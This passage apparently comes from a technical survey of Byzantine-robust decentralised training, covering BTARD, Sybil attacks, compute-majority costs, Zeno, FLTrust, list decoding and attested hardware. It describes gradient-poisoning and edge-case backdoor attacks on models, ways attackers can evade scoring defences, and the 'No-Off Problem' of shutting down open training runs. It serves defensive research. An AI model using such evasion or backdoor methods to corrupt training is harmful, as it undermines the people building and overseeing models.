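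Stopping CenteredClip early reduced the final accuracy. With τ = 1 it sometimes needed up to 50 iterations to converge, although Karimireddy and colleagues had found that one was often enough in their experiments. Another reason to run it to convergence is that the test numbers in BTARD add up to zero only then.

### Language models and 64 machines

The second experiment trained ALBERT-large, a language model whose layers share their weights, so its gradients are small enough to send over slower connections. Seven of the 16 machines were Byzantine, and there was one validator. Without attacks, BTARD's final loss was at most 1.3% higher than that of ordinary all-reduce. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered in much less time than it would have needed to reach the same point from scratch. It recovered faster with the smaller clipping radius.

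Gorbunov and colleagues excluded "A Little Is Enough" and inner product manipulation from the language-model tests because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce round at every step to coordinate, which is hard to do efficiently on real machines. That difficulty may deter some attackers. The excluded attacks include the only one that had required a second validator.

They then repeated the experiment on 64 machines, 31 of them Byzantine, with four validators, once for each of the two attacks that had been most effective. The sign-reversing attack did the most damage after about 20 steps. BTARD banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its original curve after about 150. The simple calculation gives about 51 steps here, so the bans took two to three times as long as expected. The paper contains no analysis of ban times that would explain the difference.

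In these experiments, 44% and 48% of the workers were Byzantine, far above the limit in the theorems. BTARD can evidently tolerate more attackers than has been proven, at least against these attacks. The attackers kept attacking until the network banned them, which makes them relatively easy to catch. No test covered attackers who attack only in the last few steps or who use the removal rule to drive out honest workers.

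### Later work

*Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (Tupitsa, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) extends the random checks to problems in which training doesn't simply minimise one loss. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one model produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, so an improvement for one is a setback for the other. Gorbunov is a co-author, and the BTARD paper credits Tupitsa with finding inaccuracies in the proofs of two lemmas.

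Their version is simpler than BTARD. It averages the workers' gradients and accepts the mean only if enough workers, counted against a threshold of n/2, find it close to their own. When a validator's result differs from that of the worker it is checking, both are removed, so the other workers don't have to recompute anything. The honest majority therefore matters more than in BTARD, where the other workers recompute the result to find out who lied. In return, the method converges to any desired accuracy without large batches. The only earlier method for such problems needed large batches and a Byzantine share below one sixteenth. Like BTARD, the new method requires all honest workers to draw on the same data.

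The most direct criticism concerns models too large for one worker. In pipeline parallelism, each worker holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to a worker with the next layers. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) argue that defences such as BTARD don't protect this exchange, because there is nothing to average. A false result goes straight to the next worker, whose honest calculation then also looks wrong. They add that random checks are too slow, since some attacks ruin training within a few steps.

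The objection about speed applies to random checks used alone. In data-parallel training, BTARD also limits the damage from each step by clipping, but a pipeline has no comparable limit on the results that workers pass along. Several workers usually hold the same layers and average their gradients for them, and clipping could still protect that averaging.

Dolatabadi and colleagues instead place trusted verifier machines between the stages of the pipeline. Each verifier keeps a running average of the results that pass through it and flags workers whose results are unusually far from that average. The network bans a worker immediately for an extreme deviation or after five milder ones, but a worker can clear a milder violation with 100 clean steps in a row. They used this method to train language models of up to four billion parameters on as many as 176 workers.

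The verifiers don't repeat any of the workers' calculations, so they need little enough compute to run on ordinary processors. However, the method requires trusted machines, an initial phase with only honest workers, and honest workers for the first and last layers. It also assumes that fewer than half of the workers in every stage are malicious. In a network of 160 workers with ten in each stage, five malicious workers in the same stage, only 3% of the total, would violate this condition.

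## From a share of workers to a share of compute

The theorems on robust aggregation are stated in terms of the number of workers, and BTARD starts from a fixed list of them. On an open network, a worker is only an identity, usually a cryptographic key that anyone can generate in a fraction of a second, so one person with a single computer can create more workers than everyone else combined.

### Sybil attacks

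*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the attack and showed how hard it is to prevent. A machine on a network receives only messages from the others, so it can't tell from them alone whether two identities belong to two machines or to one. To check, it can use a trusted agency, test the identities itself, or rely on identities it has already accepted.

A trusted agency solves the problem, but a network that uses one is no longer permissionless. Some networks depend on an agency implicitly. Douceur mentions a storage system that identifies machines partly by their internet addresses and so relies on the organisation that allocates addresses.

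To test identities directly, a machine can set each of them a task that one computer could not do twice in the time allowed. In one such puzzle, the challenger sends a random number, and the other side has to find additions to it that make the hash of the whole end in a given number of zeros. Each further zero doubles the expected work, while checking the answer always takes one hash. Douceur proved that such tests have two limits:

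- A computer with ten times the power of the weakest machine that has to pass can pass as ten identities.
- If the tests don't all happen at the same time, one computer can pass as any number of identities by solving one puzzle after another.

Vouching is an even weaker defense. If a newcomer needs ten existing members to vouch for it, an attacker with ten accepted identities can add as many more as it likes. Even a single weak machine can get ten identities accepted if 100 honest machines run their tests at different times, because it can present a different identity to each group of ten.

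Douceur concluded that without an agency, a large network would need machines with nearly equal resources and would have to test them all at the same time, and that neither is realistic. A training network has an advantage over the systems Douceur considered, because its members already do heavy computation at every step and others can check it.

### Making newcomers compute

Gorbunov and colleagues use this work as the test. In the main version of BTARD, workers can leave but nobody can join. An appendix adds a probation period for newcomers:

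1. A newcomer starts with an empty public record. At each step it computes the gradient for its assigned batch and adds a signed hash of it to the record.
2. The other workers leave its gradients out of the average. It may not average slices or serve as a validator.
3. Randomly drawn validators recompute some of its gradients, and the network bans it if one is false.
4. After T approved checks it becomes a full member. It must go on publishing hashes and passing checks for as long as it stays, and one missing hash is enough for a ban.

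If many newcomers arrived at once, each would be checked less often, so the network considers at most half as many newcomers as it has full members. The rest wait in a queue.

In the earlier example of 100 workers, five validators and a Byzantine share of 40%, an honest validator checks a given worker about once in 33 steps. With T = 75, probation would last about 2,500 steps, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 run. Gorbunov and colleagues want probation to last long enough for the model to recover from an attack and make some progress before banned attackers can qualify again. When nearly half of the workers were Byzantine, a tenth of the run was more than three times as long as the longest recovery they saw. When about 20% were Byzantine, a hundredth of the run was enough.

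Splitting a computer between two identities doesn't pay. Suppose an attacker with one GPU computes an honest gradient for identity A with probability p and for identity B otherwise, and invents the other one. The expected number of identities that pass all T checks is

pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ.

The expected number of identities that pass is 1 if the attacker supports only one identity. If it divides its time equally between two identities and T is 10, the expected number is 0.002, and the chance that both pass is about one in a million.

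The attacker also can't collect identities one after another. If it moves its GPU from identity A to identity B, a validator will catch A after about 33 steps on average, long before B has finished its 2,500. Because the test never ends, it meets the requirement that all identities be tested at the same time.

Gorbunov and colleagues call the scheme a heuristic, and their convergence proofs cover only a fixed set of workers. With open membership, a banned attacker can return under a new name after another 2,500 honest steps. An attacker that keeps doing this attacks in only about 1.3% of steps, but the proof that attacks eventually stop no longer applies. An open network also has to keep clipping gradients and accept the slight distortion this causes. The proofs assume an infinite clipping radius, which avoids this distortion. Clipping worked well in the BTARD experiments, but they used a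 fixed list of workers.

### The bound in terms of compute

Suppose that it takes c units of compute per step to keep one identity in good standing. Honest participants with a total compute of H can support H/c identities, and an attacker with compute A can support at most A/c. The Byzantine share of identities is then

(A/c) / (A/c + H/c) = A/(A + H).

The cost c cancels, so the share of identities equals the share of compute. It stays below one half only while A is less than H. For any other limit δ on the Byzantine share, the condition is

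A < δ/(1 − δ) · H.

| Limit on the Byzantine share of workers | Compute an outsider can add before reaching it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% of the honest compute |
| 25% | 33% |
| 33.3% | 50% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% |

BTARD's main convergence theorems allow a Byzantine share of about a tenth, so they no longer apply if an outsider joins with a ninth as much compute as the honest participants have.

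The table applies to outsiders, whose machines add to the total. To reach one half in a network of 100 honest GPUs, an outsider needs another 100. Someone who hacks the existing machines or bribes their owners needs only 50, because each captured GPU adds to A and reduces H. An attacker could also add 50 GPUs and capture 25, which leaves 75 on each side.

Converting a share of workers into a share of compute assumes that every identity has to do the same amount of work and keep doing it. If the network tested newcomers only once, an attacker could use the same GPU to qualify any number of identities.

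Identities must also be unable to share or steal results. In BTARD, every worker has its own batch and so a different gradient to compute. Schemes such as DRACO deliberately give several workers the same batch, so an attacker with five identities in one group could compute the gradient once, submit it five times and have it counted as five votes.

Gorbunov and colleagues also assume that nobody can get the same gradient with less computation. With exact hashes, a shortcut has to reproduce every digit, but a check that tolerates small differences would also accept a close approximation. If an attacker could produce one with half the computation, the same GPUs would support twice as many identities.

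Even if all of this holds, validation lowers the limit slightly. A Byzantine validator that skips its check frees its GPU for that step. If five of 100 workers are validators, an attacker with 20 GPUs has about one free at any time and can use it to support a 21st identity. The attacker can therefore reach half of the identities with about 48.7% of the compute.

### Patience, rented hardware and unequal machines

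Probation tests whether a worker can compute gradients, but it can't detect the owner's intentions. An attacker with as much compute as everyone else combined can qualify without sending a false gradient. The queue only delays it: a network with 100 full members accepts 50 newcomers at a time, so 100 attackers would need two rounds, or about 5,000 steps. While the attacker waits, its honest gradients help the training run, and it earns money if the network pays for contributions. The attackers in the BTARD experiments were always a minority that the network could ban, but a majority can use the removal rule to expel every honest worker.

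Honest compute can also fall. If an attacker has 40 GPUs and the rest of the network has 60 honest ones, the attacker gains a majority when more than 20 of the honest GPUs are offline.

Renting hardware instead of buying it makes the attack cheaper, because the bound depends on who controls the compute during the run. The 16-worker language-model test took 28.6 seconds per step, and at that rate 2,500 steps take about 20 hours. An attacker could rent GPUs for a few days, qualify, attack and return them.

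When machines differ greatly in capacity, shares of identities match shares of compute only if honest owners use all of their capacity. Suppose an honest network consists of 90 home computers with one unit of compute each and ten servers with ten units each, 190 units in all. If every owner registers once, there are 100 honest identities, and an attacker needs only 100 units to match them, or 34% of the new total of 290. The servers would be idle for nine tenths of each step, while an attacker would run ten identities on the same hardware. To restore the limit of one half, honest owners would also have to run as many identities as their hardware supports, or the network would have to weight each worker by the number of verified gradients it computes.

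Even then, honest participants must spend computation in proportion to what the attacker spends. Gupta, Saia and Young, in *Peace Through Superior Puzzling*, describe this as the main drawback of existing defences based on puzzles. In a training network, most of the honest participants' computation at least improves the model.

### Hashes and deposits

Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, faced the same problem. Its users must agree on the order of payments so that nobody can spend the same coin twice. In *Bitcoin*, Nakamoto (2008) rejected a vote by internet address because one person can obtain many addresses. Instead, computers compete to solve a hash puzzle for each new block of payments, and everyone accepts the chain of blocks that took the most work. The network thus counts hashes, which Nakamoto describes as "one-CPU-one-vote".

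An attacker with less than half of the computing power can occasionally overtake the honest chain by luck, so a seller should wait for several blocks before treating a payment as final. To keep the risk below 0.1%, the seller has to wait for 5 blocks if the attacker has 10% of the power, 24 blocks at 30% and 340 blocks at 45%. At ten minutes per block, the longest of these waits is more than two days. An attacker with half of the power or more will eventually catch up.

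An attacker with a majority of a cryptocurrency's compute can reverse its own recent payments. It can't create coins outside the rules or spend other people's, because every user can check a payment with little compute and will reject an invalid one. A majority can do more harm in a training network, where checking every gradient would take too much compute.

Nakamoto expected that a majority would find it more profitable to earn new coins honestly than to undermine its own wealth. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) describe a newer version of this argument in *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*. Bitcoin miners now use chips that can only compute one hash function. If someone attacked, users could switch to another function and make every miner's chips worthless, including the attacker's. GPUs have many other uses, so an attacker's hardware would keep its value after an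 attack on a training run.

Budish and colleagues prove that this collateral damage is unavoidable if honest participants may go offline and an attacker holds at least half of the resource. Under those conditions, no protocol can guarantee that an attack will cost the attacker anything without also hurting honest participants. Suppose two groups each hold half of the resource. One secretly builds its own version of history as if the other didn't exist, then publishes it. A newcomer sees two equally well-supported histories and can't tell which group was hiding, just as the server in the example with two tasks couldn't tell which half of the workers was honest.

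Punishment can be more precise if participants deposit money that they lose for breaking the rules. Budish and colleagues give such a protocol, which can punish only the attacker if the attacker holds less than two thirds of the deposits, honest depositors stay online, and messages arrive within a known time. Someone who signs two conflicting votes leaves evidence that anyone can check. In a training network, the signed hash of a false gradient could be similar evidence.

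Ethereum counts deposits instead of hashes. Each validator deposits 32 ether, the network's currency, and votes on new blocks. The Ethereum project's guide *Ethereum proof-of-stake attack and defense* lists what an attacker can do with different shares of the deposits. With a third, it can stop the network from finalising blocks. With just over a third and control over the timing of messages, it can get two conflicting histories finalised, but it forfeits its whole deposit. With more than half, it can censor and reorder new transactions, and with two thirds it can also rewrite finalised ones. New deposits have to wait in a queue, so doubling the total would take about 200 days. As a last resort, users can agree to continue from an honest minority's version of the chain, which would make the attacker's deposit nearly worthless.

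| What the network counts | What a majority can do | What the attacker stands to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | Win every vote | Almost nothing |
| Verified gradients (BTARD) | Expel honest workers and steer the model | The cost of running or renting GPUs |
| Hashes (Bitcoin) | Reverse its own recent payments | Its chips, if users change the hash function |
| Deposits (Ethereum) | Censor and reorder transactions | Its deposit |

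Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, describes a design in which contributors deposit a small amount of money before sending a gradient. The network recomputes some gradients, allowing for rounding differences, and destroys the contributor's deposit if a gradient is wrong.

The deposit has to be large compared with the cost of a gradient. If an honest check catches 3% of false gradients, a worker that skips a calculation always saves its cost but loses the deposit only 3% of the time, so the deposit has to be more than 33 times the cost of a gradient. This deters people who want payment without doing the work, but someone who wants to ruin the model may be willing to pay. At the minimum deposit, a saboteur loses on average only as much per false gradient as an honest worker spends on a true one.

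Another drawback Long names is that contributors need spare money as well as a computer. The design must also specify who decides that a gradient is wrong. If a committee votes, a Byzantine majority can destroy honest workers' deposits. If voting power depended only on deposits, an attacker could buy a majority without owning a GPU.

### What a majority would cost

According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the largest active network it found in December 2025 had an effective throughput of about 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. A frontier data centre could reach about 3 × 10²⁰, so an outsider could match the network with about 0.3% of such a data centre's capacity.

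An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second. At the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumes for data centres, about 1,500 chips would be enough. That is about one in 10,000 of the world's stock, which Epoch AI estimates at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, they would cost roughly $70,000 a day. Utilisation is usually lower over the internet, which would raise the cost, but many companies and any state could afford even several times this sum. By comparison, the Ethereum guide puts a majority of deposits at just under $19 billion, which varies with the price of ether, and Epoch AI values the hardware and sites behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion.

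The imbalance is partly structural because, as Long points out, the owner of a data centre can join an open run, but volunteers can't add their home computers to a company's closed one. Volunteers alone are unlikely to correct it. The largest volunteer computing project so far, the protein simulator Folding@home, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, less than 1% of the data centre's figure.

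Payment attracts far more hardware. Long estimates that Bitcoin drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times the power needed to run the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Epoch AI thinks training networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. After that growth, matching the largest network would take between a tenth of one 2025 data centre and nine whole ones. The compute used in decentralised training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with about fivefold for frontier training, but Epoch AI doesn't expect it to catch up this decade.

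### Derailing a dangerous run

A low price for a majority of the compute makes a network less secure, but it could also help outsiders stop a network that was training something dangerous. A few people can shut down a data centre, whereas an open network keeps running as long as enough participants stay, and they may be earning money from it. Long, who works at Pluralis Research, which develops decentralised training, calls the difficulty of shutting down such a network the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the most serious long-term risk of the approach.

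Long suggests that outsiders could stop such a run by repeatedly joining and sending bad gradients. This would be expensive and make no commercial sense, but a government might do it in an emergency. The attack works only if the checks are imperfect, as they are when a network relies on deposits and occasional recomputation. If the network could verify every gradient almost perfectly with little compute, almost no bad gradients would reach the model, and governments might be left with physical measures such as cutting communication lines.

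The compute bound gives a rough estimate of how much compute this emergency brake requires. To use it against a protocol that needs an honest majority, a government would have needed about 1,500 H100s at the end of 2025. If the largest network grew 3,000-fold, the government would need 4.5 million, more than a quarter of the stock that Epoch AI counted. The brake would become impractical just as networks became large enough to train the most capable models.

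Submitting bad gradients is also a limited way to slow or stop a training run. Participants can go back to a saved copy of the model and continue with stricter admission rules, and bad gradients don't stop copies that are already in use. Any vandal or competitor with enough compute can use the same method against a harmless run, so a network can't leave itself vulnerable to governments alone.

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, look at shutdown from regulators' point of view. When a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can copy them, but running the model for many users still takes specialised chips, mostly in data centres where authorities can intervene. A peer-to-peer network with no central server would remove that point of intervention for training, and perhaps for use as well. They found no training protocol that was fully decentralised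 in 2025, although some developers were aiming for it. Most networks had a server that synchronised the model or an organisation that coordinated the work. While that remains true, authorities can stop training more simply with a court order to the organisation than by flooding the network with bad gradients.

Some also argue that open networks reduce risk. Long expects the data and training methods to be public, and proposes dividing the model among participants so that none of them can extract it and remove its safeguards. The second benefit depends on making models impossible to extract, which is still an open research problem in the proposal. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised training is good overall. They see it as a possible counterweight to the power of a few large companies, and think governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the frontier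 and defences against misuse improve.

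## Training when most workers are dishonest

Some methods still work when 60% or more of the workers are Byzantine. They are consistent with the impossibility proof because each drops one of its premises. A server with trusted data does not have to rely only on the workers' messages. A server that may return several models does not have to pick the right one. A server can also use special hardware to verify which workers run the prescribed software. The remaining premise, that both scenarios are possible, fails when attackers can do only limited harm, as in the label-poisoning case that Peng and colleagues studied.

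### Trying out each gradient

A server that holds a few trusted examples can test a gradient before using it. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, let the server draw a handful of examples at every step and compute their average loss f_r. Each gradient u then gets the score

f_r(x) − f_r(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖².

The first two terms measure how much the loss would fall if the model took a step along u, and the last term is a small penalty for long vectors. The server drops the b gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

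Suppose the loss is x²/2, the model is at x = 1 and the step size is 0.1. Three honest workers send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and four attackers send −100, so the median is −100. With ρ = 0.0005, the honest gradients score about 0.09 to 0.10, and each −100 scores about −65. Dropping the four lowest-scoring gradients leaves the three honest ones, which average 1.0. The score measures a gradient's usefulness rather than its sender's honesty, so an attacker that sent 10 would score 0.45, higher than any honest worker, because that step would land exactly on the minimum.

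As with random checks, the server draws its examples only after all the gradients have arrived, so attackers can't tailor their gradients to them.

Xie and colleagues tested Zeno by training a small network on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers, of which 8 or 12 were faulty. Zeno used four examples to compute each score. The faulty workers either trained on false labels or sent gradients with the sign reversed. With 12 faulty workers, Zeno was the only rule that converged in every test, though more slowly than training without faults. Neither attack was designed to evade Zeno's scoring.

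Zeno needs only one honest worker in theory, but the operator has to set b at least as high as the number of Byzantine workers. Setting b higher than that increases the error that remains in the convergence bound. With 12 Byzantine workers out of 20, this error is V/4 for b = 12 and 5V for b = 16, where V is the variance of an honest gradient.

*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) also points out a gap in the proof of that bound. The proof treats the trusted examples as independent of the updated model, although the server has just used them to choose the update. Gradients chosen because they do well on four particular examples will on average do less well on the rest of the data. This undermines the theoretical argument that one example per score is enough, although one example did work in a test with eight faulty workers.

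As a replacement, Molodtsov and colleagues propose BANT, which keeps a fixed set of N trusted examples. It weights each gradient by how much that gradient lowers the loss on these examples, mixes in the worker's earlier weights, and ignores any gradient that would raise the loss. The operator does not have to guess the number of attackers, and one honest worker is again enough. But progress slows proportionally as the honest share falls. With ten honest workers out of 100, the main term of the bound takes ten times as many steps to shrink to a given size as it would if all 100 were honest.

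### Comparing directions with the server's own gradient

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use trusted data differently. They designed their method for federated learning. The server collects a small "root dataset", 100 examples in most of their tests, and computes its own update g₀ from it. Worker i's update gᵢ gets the trust score

TSᵢ = max(0, ⟨gᵢ, g₀⟩ / (‖gᵢ‖ · ‖g₀‖)).

This is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, or zero if the angle is more than 90 degrees. The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and takes the weighted average:

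F = (1/Σⱼ TSⱼ) · Σᵢ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖/‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ.

Both precautions matter. When Cao and colleagues allowed negative scores, the error rate on handwritten digits rose to 90% or more under every attack. When they left out the rescaling, attackers who sent greatly enlarged updates raised the error rate to 94%.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. The last column shows the attack that hurt each rule most, which could be one tailored to that rule.

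| Rule | Error without attack | Error under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 16% | 90% |
| Krum | 54% | 90% |
| Trimmed mean | 24% | 72% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 25% | 82% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 20% |

With more attackers, the results depend on the dataset. Against an attack optimised for FLTrust, the error stayed close to that of averaging without an attack with up to 60% malicious workers on CIFAR-10, but only up to 40% on movement data from smartphones. For one version of the digits test, the paper gives the tolerated share as "up to 90%" in one passage and "over 40%" in another, so the 90% figure may not be reliable.

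The formula gives weight only to vectors within 90 degrees of g₀, so their average is also within 90 degrees, and a small enough step always lowers the loss on the server's own batch. But an attacker can send a vector at 80 degrees to g₀, which is almost perpendicular to it and still scores 0.174. Honest scores may be hardly higher, because gradient noise also turns honest vectors away from g₀. If 40 honest workers score 0.2 each and 60 attackers score 0.174 each, the attackers have 57% of the total weight.

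### How much clean data, and what it misses

A hundred examples were enough for FLTrust in these tests, and using 500 reduced the errors only slightly. The theorem covers any number of malicious workers, but it is far less favourable than the tests because its error bound grows with √(d/N), where d is the number of parameters and N the size of the root dataset. With a million parameters and 100 examples, that factor is 100. For BANT, the part of the error bound that comes from the limited sample shrinks roughly as 1/N. *FedGuard* (2025), a later method for federated learning, aims to need much less trusted data than FLTrust and to defend against attackers who change their method from round to round.

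It matters more that the sample is representative. Cao and colleagues varied the share of the root dataset that came from a single class. On CIFAR-10, the error under the optimised attack was 20% with a balanced root dataset, 27% when one class made up 40% of it, and 68% when one class made up 60%. When the whole root dataset came from one class, training failed even without an attack. The examples also have to be clean, so the operator can't download them from a source that attackers can edit. Employees can easily label 100 pictures, but assembling a small sample that represents everything a language model should learn is much harder.

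Even a clean, balanced sample reveals only the behaviour that its examples test. An attacker can add a component to an honest gradient that changes the model's behaviour on rare inputs and leaves the loss on the sample almost unchanged. Zeno's score would barely change, and neither would the angle in FLTrust if the addition was small. *Attack of the Tails* (2020) calls this an edge-case backdoor, which makes the model fail on inputs that look easy but are unlikely to occur in the training or test data. If such inputs make up one in 10,000 examples, a random sample of 100 has about a 1% chance of containing one. The paper also gives theoretical reasons to think that nobody can detect backdoors efficiently in general.

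FLTrust stopped one kind of backdoor, which uses a visible pattern as the trigger. When 20% of the workers were malicious, the attack succeeded on at most 3% of inputs marked with the pattern. Those attackers relied on enlarging their updates, which FLTrust's rescaling undoes. The tests did not include edge-case backdoors. Recomputing a gradient exposes a hidden component whatever its purpose, so it is a stronger check than FLTrust in this respect.

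### Returning a list of models

A learner that can't tell which half of its data is honest can still report an answer for each half. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies this approach, called list-decodable learning. A fraction α of the data is genuine and the rest is arbitrary. The algorithm must output at most m answers, at least one of which is within a distance ε of the truth.

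The list needs about 1/α entries. In the earlier example, ten workers had losses with minima at 0 or 100. If only two of them are honest, the eight attackers can form four more pairs, so that the five pairs appear to have losses with minima at 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400. Any pair could be the honest one. A list of four answers misses at least one of these minima, and the attackers can put them as far apart as they like.

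A list of about this length is also enough, because the honest data form a cluster with a share α of the points, and there is room for at most 1/α separate clusters of that size. False data close to the honest cluster can shift its centre only slightly, and false data further away end up in a cluster of their own. For strongly convex losses, Charikar and colleagues prove that at most 1/((1 − η)α) candidates suffice for any η up to one half. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.1, that is five. The best candidate's error is at most of order

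(S/κ) · √(log(2/α)/(αη)),

where S is the spread of the honest gradients along their most variable direction and κ measures how strongly the losses curve upwards. Going from 40% honest data to 10% makes this bound about 2.7 times as large.

According to *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019), the error often has to increase without limit as α approaches zero. A longer list can reduce the error, but *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that reaching a small error ε may require at least exp(c · log²(1/α)/ε²) entries, where c is a constant. Halving the error then raises this minimum to its fourth power.

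A little verified data is enough to choose the right candidate from the list. Suppose each verified example is more likely than not to favour the right candidate over a given wrong one. The chance that the wrong one wins over k examples then falls exponentially with k, so ruling out all m − 1 wrong candidates takes only about log m examples. Charikar and colleagues call this combination of a large untrusted dataset and a small verified one the semi-verified model. For some simple losses, they need just one verified example. Most of the narrowing comes from the untrusted data, which replace a factor of √d in the error bound with 1/√α. With a million parameters (d) and 20% honest data (α), the factor is 2.2 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

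These results require convex losses, so they do not apply to neural networks. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the general bound is too loose to be useful even for a standard linear classifier.

### LiD-FL

Applying list decoding to every training step would soon produce too many models. Five candidates per step make 25 models after two steps and almost ten million after ten. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, keep the list short by letting the workers vote. The server holds q models and no data. In each round:

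1. The server picks one model from the list and one worker, both at random, and the worker trains that model on its own data.
2. The server adds the result to the list, which now has q + 1 models.
3. Every worker votes for one model. Honest workers choose the one with the lowest loss on their own validation data.
4. The server deletes the model with the fewest votes.

A vote can work without an honest majority because it only has to keep a good model on the list. With 35 workers, 14 of them honest, and q = 2, each vote is among three models. If the honest workers agree, their favourite gets 14 votes. To have it deleted, the attackers would have to give each of the other two models at least 14 votes, which takes 28, and they have only 21. In general, q must be at least 1/γ, rounded down, where γ is the honest share of workers, so the server needs a lower bound on γ to choose q.

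The method is slow because a round improves the best model only if the server picks both that model, with probability 1/q, and an honest worker, with probability γ. In the example, this happens on average in one round out of five. With 80% Byzantine workers and q = 5, it happens in one out of 25. Only one worker trains in each round, so the method also loses the main benefit of data-parallel training. Liu and colleagues suggest using robust aggregation to produce the candidates instead, and report better results from a first test. Their convergence proof covers strongly convex losses and workers with similar data.

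The LiD-FL experiments used 35 workers, with Byzantine shares of 40%, 60% and 80%. At 60%, a small neural network trained with LiD-FL to recognise handwritten characters reached at least 71% accuracy under each of six attacks. Four other methods, including the plain mean and two kinds of median, each fell to 1% or less under their worst attack. Against random noise, however, a rule that limits the length of updates did better than LiD-FL, reaching 78%. When attackers voted at random for any model except the best, instead of always for the worst, LiD-FL's accuracy under the "A Little Is Enough" attack fell from 72% to 60%.

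These figures are for the best model on the final list, so they apply only if someone can identify that model. In federated learning, each honest participant can do so with its own data, which it has reason to trust. A project that wants to publish a single model needs verified data or another trusted way to choose it.

### Attested hardware

Remote attestation would let a server tell which workers run the right program by using trusted execution environments, the sealed processor parts described earlier. Each worker's chip computes a hash of the program inside the sealed part and signs it with a secret key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The server checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the official training software, and ignores workers that fail either check. If the attestation is sound, one genuine worker is enough to supply a usable gradient, however many others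 the server rejects.

A valid signature would show that a certain program ran on a genuine chip and produced a certain output. The program itself would have to check the hash of its assigned batch, because the signature would not prove that the input was honest. The signature also would not rule out a bug in the program or the silent hardware errors that affect even honest machines. The owner could still switch the machine off or withhold its messages.

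Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, suggest using SGX, Intel's version of this technology, to ensure that each data source correctly computes how much its private data differ from a trusted reference dataset. Training a large model is more demanding, because either the GPU must belong to the sealed environment or a sealed processor must check the GPU's work.

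In return, the server has to trust the manufacturer to keep its signing keys secret, certify only genuine chips and design them without exploitable flaws. If the manufacturer fails at any of these, the damage does not scale with the attacker's share of workers or compute. Anyone who extracted a valid key from one chip might be able to imitate a genuine worker in ordinary software, perhaps many times over, and a design flaw could affect every machine of the same type. Volunteers whose hardware lacks the feature could not take part.

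### Could the server train alone?

A server with enough trusted data and compute does not need the workers, and the theorem for FLTrust seems to support this objection. It bounds the distance between the combined update and the true gradient by three times the error of the server's own gradient, g₀, plus twice the length of the true gradient. Using g₀ alone would give a smaller bound. The theorem therefore limits the harm malicious workers can do, but it does not show that honest workers help.

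Experiments show that using untrusted workers can be better than training on trusted data alone when trusted data are scarce. A model that Cao and colleagues trained only on the 100 root examples misclassified 21% of handwritten digits, compared with 5% to 6% for FLTrust with 20% malicious workers. Konstantinov and Lampert made a broader comparison, using 500 trusted images and 59 other sources of 500 images each. Their method weighted the sources by their similarity to the trusted set. With 50 corrupted sources, it did significantly better than training on the trusted images alone in 442 of 510 comparisons and significantly worse in none. With all 59 corrupted, the two approaches did equally well. The corruptions, such as blurred images and shuffled labels, were not tailored to the method, so an attacker who knew it might do more damage.

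The server can also use its own data both to filter the workers' updates and to take training steps, as in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026). This can help even if the server's data differ somewhat from the workers', as long as that difference is small compared with the differences among the workers.

When the training data are public, as in most volunteer projects, the server has the data but lacks compute. The answer to the objection is then that checking takes less compute than training. In Zeno's experiments, each of the 20 workers computed a gradient on 100 examples, while the server evaluated the loss on four examples for each worker and four for the current model, for a total of 84 evaluations. Computing a gradient takes roughly three times as much work as evaluating the loss, so the server did about as much work as computing a gradient on 28 examples,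 while the eight honest workers contributed gradients on 800.

The advantage over having the server train alone depends on the share of workers that are honest. If the server scores each gradient on k examples and workers use batches of B, scoring takes about k/(3B) as much computation as the workers use in total. For k = 4 and B = 100, that is 1.3%, so if fewer than 1.3% of the workers are honest, the server would do better to train alone. With 100 examples per score, the break-even point rises to 33%. Scoring on more examples therefore makes sense only when more workers are honest, or when the server scores only a random sample of the gradients.

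Scoring a gradient on four examples also takes about 75 times less compute than recomputing the whole gradient, which helps explain why loss scores are attractive for open training networks. But it gives less certainty, since a gradient that lowers the loss on four examples may still carry a backdoor.

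## What open training networks rely on

Covenant-72B, published in March 2026, is a language model with 72 billion parameters that strangers trained together over the internet. Its developers had a validator choose whose contributions to include, then averaged those contributions instead of using the median, Krum or CenteredClip. Other networks work differently, and the table compares them by who may join, what the network checks and who has to be honest.

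| System | Who may join | What the system checks | Who has to be honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauntlet, used for Covenant-72B | Anyone | Whether a contribution lowers the loss | The validator that picks the contributors |
| INTELLECT-1 and Consilience | Approved participants | Participants, before they join | The organisers and most of those they approve |
| IOTA | Anyone | A randomly chosen worker's calculations | The central coordinator and the validators |
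| SENTINEL | Depends on the network | Whether results stray from a running average | The verifiers and most workers in each stage |
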